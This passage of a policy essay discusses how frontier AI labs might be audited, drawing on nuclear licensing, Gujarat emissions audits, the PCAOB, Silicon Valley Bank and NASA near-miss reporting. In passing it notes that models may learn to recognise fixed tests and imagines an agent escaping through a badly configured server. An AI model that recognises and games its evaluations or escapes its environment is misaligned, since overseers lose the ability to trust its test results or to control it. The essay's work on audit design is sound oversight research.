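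These differences make it unwise to copy nuclear licensing in detail. A licence that specified today's tests could force labs to keep using those tests after models had learned to recognise them. The older industries' experience applies best to questions of fact, such as whether a lab ran a required test and which model its staff are using.

A lab could withdraw METR's access after an unwelcome report, much as a factory in Gujarat could hire a more obliging auditor. Paying METR from a central fund wouldn't change that. To remove this pressure, someone other than management would have to choose the evaluator and guarantee access for a fixed period. A regulator could do this or, until there is one, a committee of directors who don't work for the company.

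Assigning auditors at random is harder for AI labs than for factories. Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and many auditors who could measure their emissions. There are only a few frontier developers and perhaps a handful of organisations able to examine them, some of which specialise in one kind of risk. A regulator might have to choose between two qualified teams, and a lab could reasonably object to one that had just worked for its closest competitor. Even so, the lab would have less influence over the choice of auditor than it has now.

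Repeat checks would also work for only part of an AI audit. In Gujarat a second team could measure the same chimney within days and show that the first had lied. Two honest AI evaluators can test the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is, so a regulator shouldn't pay them according to whether they agree. The regulator could still send a second team to check whether the first had run the tests it described, read the logs it cited and reported the failures it saw.

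Someone also has to oversee the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit, modelled on the PCAOB, that would set standards with government approval and could remove an auditor's accreditation. They argue that private auditors can pay specialists more than a government agency can, and that officials who lack technical knowledge can become "rubber stamps". That is part of what happened with Boeing. But Andersen had ample expertise and used some of it to help Enron. An overseer would therefore need a few experts of its own to repeat a sample of the auditors' work.

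Silicon Valley Bank's failure suggests that inspectors should settle in advance what will happen after a bad finding. Supervisors spent seven months preparing their agreement with the bank, which is long enough for almost two major AI model releases. A rule could require a lab to suspend the use of a model if the lab failed to answer a serious finding within, say, ten days. This would sometimes delay a safe model, but without it the finding could still be under discussion when the next model was released.

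NASA's approach to near misses could also help, because labs build similar tools and can make similar mistakes. An engineer who learned that an agent had escaped through a badly configured server could report it to a neutral body, which would warn other labs without naming hers. She would need protection from dismissal as well as from punishment by a regulator, since she has more reason to fear her employer. With so few labs, some details could reveal which one had the problem, so the neutral body might have to leave them out or wait until two labs had reported the same fault.
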